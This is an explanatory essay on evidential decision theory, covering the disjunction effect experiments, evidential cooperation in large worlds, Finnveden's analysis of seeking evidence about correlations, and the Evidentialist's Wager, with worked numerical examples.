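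An evidential reasoner might behave this way, because her choice is evidence about the other player's move only while she doesn't know that move. She accepts the sure-thing principle only when her choice and the unknown fact are independent.

Shafir and Tversky think instead that people facing uncertainty fail to consider each possibility properly, and they interpret Newcomb's problem the same way. They also describe "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing they can. Either way, the experiments show how people reason about a stranger's choice, but they don't show whether that choice matches their own.

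Comparing percentages can exaggerate an effect like this. Suppose 5% of people cooperate when they know the other player has defected, 15% when they know he has cooperated, and 18% when they don't know what he did. Those 18% could all be people who would cooperate in one of the first two situations, so perhaps nobody has violated the principle. If 40% cooperated when they didn't know, at least half of them must have violated it.

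Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the same effect when she asked players to guess the other player's move instead of telling them what it was. She also found it in a game that wasn't a dilemma. A player who has only guessed the other's move is still uncertain about it, so the player's own choice should still be evidence of it. Croson's results therefore fit evidential reasoning no better than they fit the idea that people don't think the possibilities through.

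It is also unclear how general the effect is. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers a companion paper that Tversky and Shafir published in the same year. A 2021 replication tested two problems, neither of them a prisoner's dilemma. It found a somewhat larger effect than the original study in a problem about paying to learn something before deciding, but no effect in a problem about risky choices.

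To measure the correlation, one would have to pair people who think alike, separate them, and compare how often they make the same choice with how often random pairs do. A high rate of matching wouldn't show a correlation by itself, because it could just mean that nearly everyone defects.

### Partners beyond the reach of light

In 2017 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld described a kind of cooperation between agents who are physically unable to interact. Its supporters now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. Many cosmologists think the universe may be vastly larger than the part we can see, or even infinite. If so, it probably contains a great many agents who think about decisions as we do. Because space is expanding, no signal will ever pass between us and the most distant of them, so they can't reward or punish us for what we do.

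Suppose that we want there to be happy lives and a distant civilisation wants there to be beautiful crystals, and neither of us minds where they are. We could make some crystals here without setting back our own aims much. If we do, that is evidence that agents who reason as we do are making similar concessions, and some of them will be creating happy lives in places we can't reach. For this reason, Oesterheld proposes that we should give some weight to other agents' aims. We can help only agents who care about what happens in our region, which rules out an alien who wants only his own comfort.

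Here the reason to help comes entirely from the correlation between the two sides' choices, and neither side needs to model the other in detail. In most discussions of acausal trade, by contrast, each side tries to predict or simulate the other and helps on condition that the other does.

A large universe might seem to make the argument overwhelming, since even a tiny correlation adds up over enough agents. But it also contains many agents who share our aims, and if we make a sacrifice, they probably will too. Let the sacrifice cost each of us 1 unit by our own standards:

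```
Gain:  N × d × h    N agents have other aims; each is more likely, by d,
                    to help if we do, and the help is worth h to us
Loss:  1 + M × e    M agents share our aims; each is more likely, by e,
                    to make the same sacrifice if we do
```

Suppose a million agents share our aims and e is 0.9, so the total loss is about 900,000. Suppose also that a billion agents have other aims, and that each one's help would be worth 0.2 to us. If d is 1%, we gain 2 million and should cooperate. If d is 0.1%, we gain only 200,000 and should not. Making the universe a thousand times larger would multiply both N and M, so it would hardly change the answer. A large universe ensures that there are partners, but whether we should cooperate with them still depends on how strong the correlations are.

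Oesterheld has a good reply to the worry that we may not be correlated with any given alien. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, if we have a small independent chance of being correlated with each of many agents, we are almost certainly correlated with some of them.

The chances of being correlated with different agents may not be independent. Perhaps all evolved creatures reason about such problems in roughly the same way, or perhaps human reasoning is unique to us. We would then probably be correlated with nobody, but have a small chance of being correlated with nearly everyone. Cooperating would start to look like giving in to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone gives up something real for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

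It is also hard to say which of an alien's options corresponds to making crystals. Supporters answer that both sides can make the same abstract commitment to give weight to the aims of everyone who cooperates in this way. That may be the best available answer, but it still requires deciding when two decisions are the same, a problem Greene and Levinstein left to the ethicist.

### Disagreeing about a correlation

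Suppose two people are planning to make the crystals together. One thinks a certain distant civilisation has a 90% chance of helping if they go ahead and a 30% chance if they don't. The other puts the chances at 31% and 30%. They will never observe the civilisation. Even if they could, they could check only one of each person's two estimates, because they will either make the crystals or not.

They could instead compare how well their methods have predicted how often similar people make matching choices, in cases where the answer later became known. If one has done better, that is a reasonable basis for choosing its estimate, but the method that best predicts neighbours' choices may be useless for predicting those of aliens.

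They might also look for more evidence, though learning what the civilisation had done would destroy the correlation. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden sets such evidence aside and asks when an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) should pay for information about the correlation itself. His answer depends on the fact that the correlation can be stronger from one agent's perspective than from the other's. If Bob has already learned a lot about what Alice will do, he learns little more about her choice from his own, but she may still learn a lot about his choice from hers.

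In one of his examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send another of them $3. Each agent's choice is evidence about only one other agent:

```
Alice  →  Bob  →  Carol  →  Alice
```

An arrow from one agent to another means that the first thinks acting in a certain way makes the second 50 percentage points more likely to act in the corresponding way. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which does Alice no good. If she sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to her. The higher chance of receiving money from Bob is worth $1.50 to her and sending the money costs $1, so she should help Carol, the person whose choice is evidence about hers.

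Now suppose each arrow is equally likely to represent a perfect correlation or none at all, and an agent can pay 10 cents to find out which. They commit to a policy before learning anything.

| Alice's policy | She expects to send | She expects to receive | Cost of the evidence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay for Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Pay for Carol only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
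| Pay for Carol only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Alice does better by checking whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers than by checking whether her choice is evidence about Bob's. The second check seems sensible, since a correlation with Bob's choice is her only reason to pay. But if she uses it, Bob will probably make the same check on Carol, and half the time he would find no correlation and send Alice nothing. If Alice uses the first check, Bob is likely to check whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, and he will pay her exactly when her policy makes a difference to what she should expect of him.

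Finnveden thinks that when correlations run equally in both directions, evidential reasoners will behave much as common sense suggests, gathering evidence that is easy to get if it could change their minds about whether cooperating is worthwhile. His results assume that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice, and that correlations arise only because the agents may be following similar procedures. These assumptions are more realistic for distant civilisations than for neighbours.

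### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who is unsure about a correlation may also be unsure whether correlations matter. In 2021 MacAskill and several colleagues argued that she should usually act as if they do. Their argument, the Evidentialist's Wager, has three steps:

1. A person who is unsure which decision theory is right should weigh what each theory says is at stake by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true.
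2. In a large world, many other agents decide as she does. Far more is therefore at stake under evidential decision theory, which counts what they do, than under causal decision theory, which counts only her own effects.
3. So even if she thinks evidential decision theory is probably false, she should generally follow its advice.

If c is her probability that evidential decision theory is true, G is what she would gain by its standards and L is what she would lose by causal standards, she should follow it when:

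```
c × G  >  (1 − c) × L
```

For example, if L is 1 and she has 10,000 correlated counterparts whose choices would each be worth 1 to her, she should follow evidential decision theory if she thinks it has more than about a 0.01% chance of being correct. The argument is aimed at people who care about good results wherever they occur, because a selfish person gains nothing when her counterparts enrich themselves.

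The first step may give an unlikely theory too much influence. Someone who is 99.9% confident in causal decision theory might have to spend her life acting on a view she considers absurd, just because more is at stake according to that view. Many supporters of evidential cooperation are also uncomfortable acting on very improbable theories, but they reply that the arguments against causal decision theory are too strong for anyone to be that confident in it.

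XOR blackmail illustrates the difficulty without distant agents. Paying the blackmailer is better by $999,000 by evidential standards, while refusing is better by $1,000 by causal standards. According to the first step, someone who gives evidential decision theory more than a 0.1% chance of being right should therefore pay. The same figures and threshold apply to sending the million to a software twin, so the wager can't justify both cooperating with the twin and refusing the blackmailer.

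The wager also requires some idea of whether the correlated effects are good. A person who gives to charity may have countless counterparts who do something similar in circumstances she can't imagine, and she may not know whether they do more good than harm. Multiplying the stakes then multiplies the possible harm too. This makes the second step much less useful for deciding what to do, though it isn't a reason to ignore her counterparts.

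If the universe is infinite, adding up the gains may not show which choice is better. By the ordinary arithmetic of infinite quantities, infinitely many counterparts who gain $2 each gain the same total as if they had gained $1 each. Some philosophers have proposed ways to compare infinite worlds that would rank the $2 outcome higher, but there is no agreed method, and the wager can't be applied to an infinite world without one.
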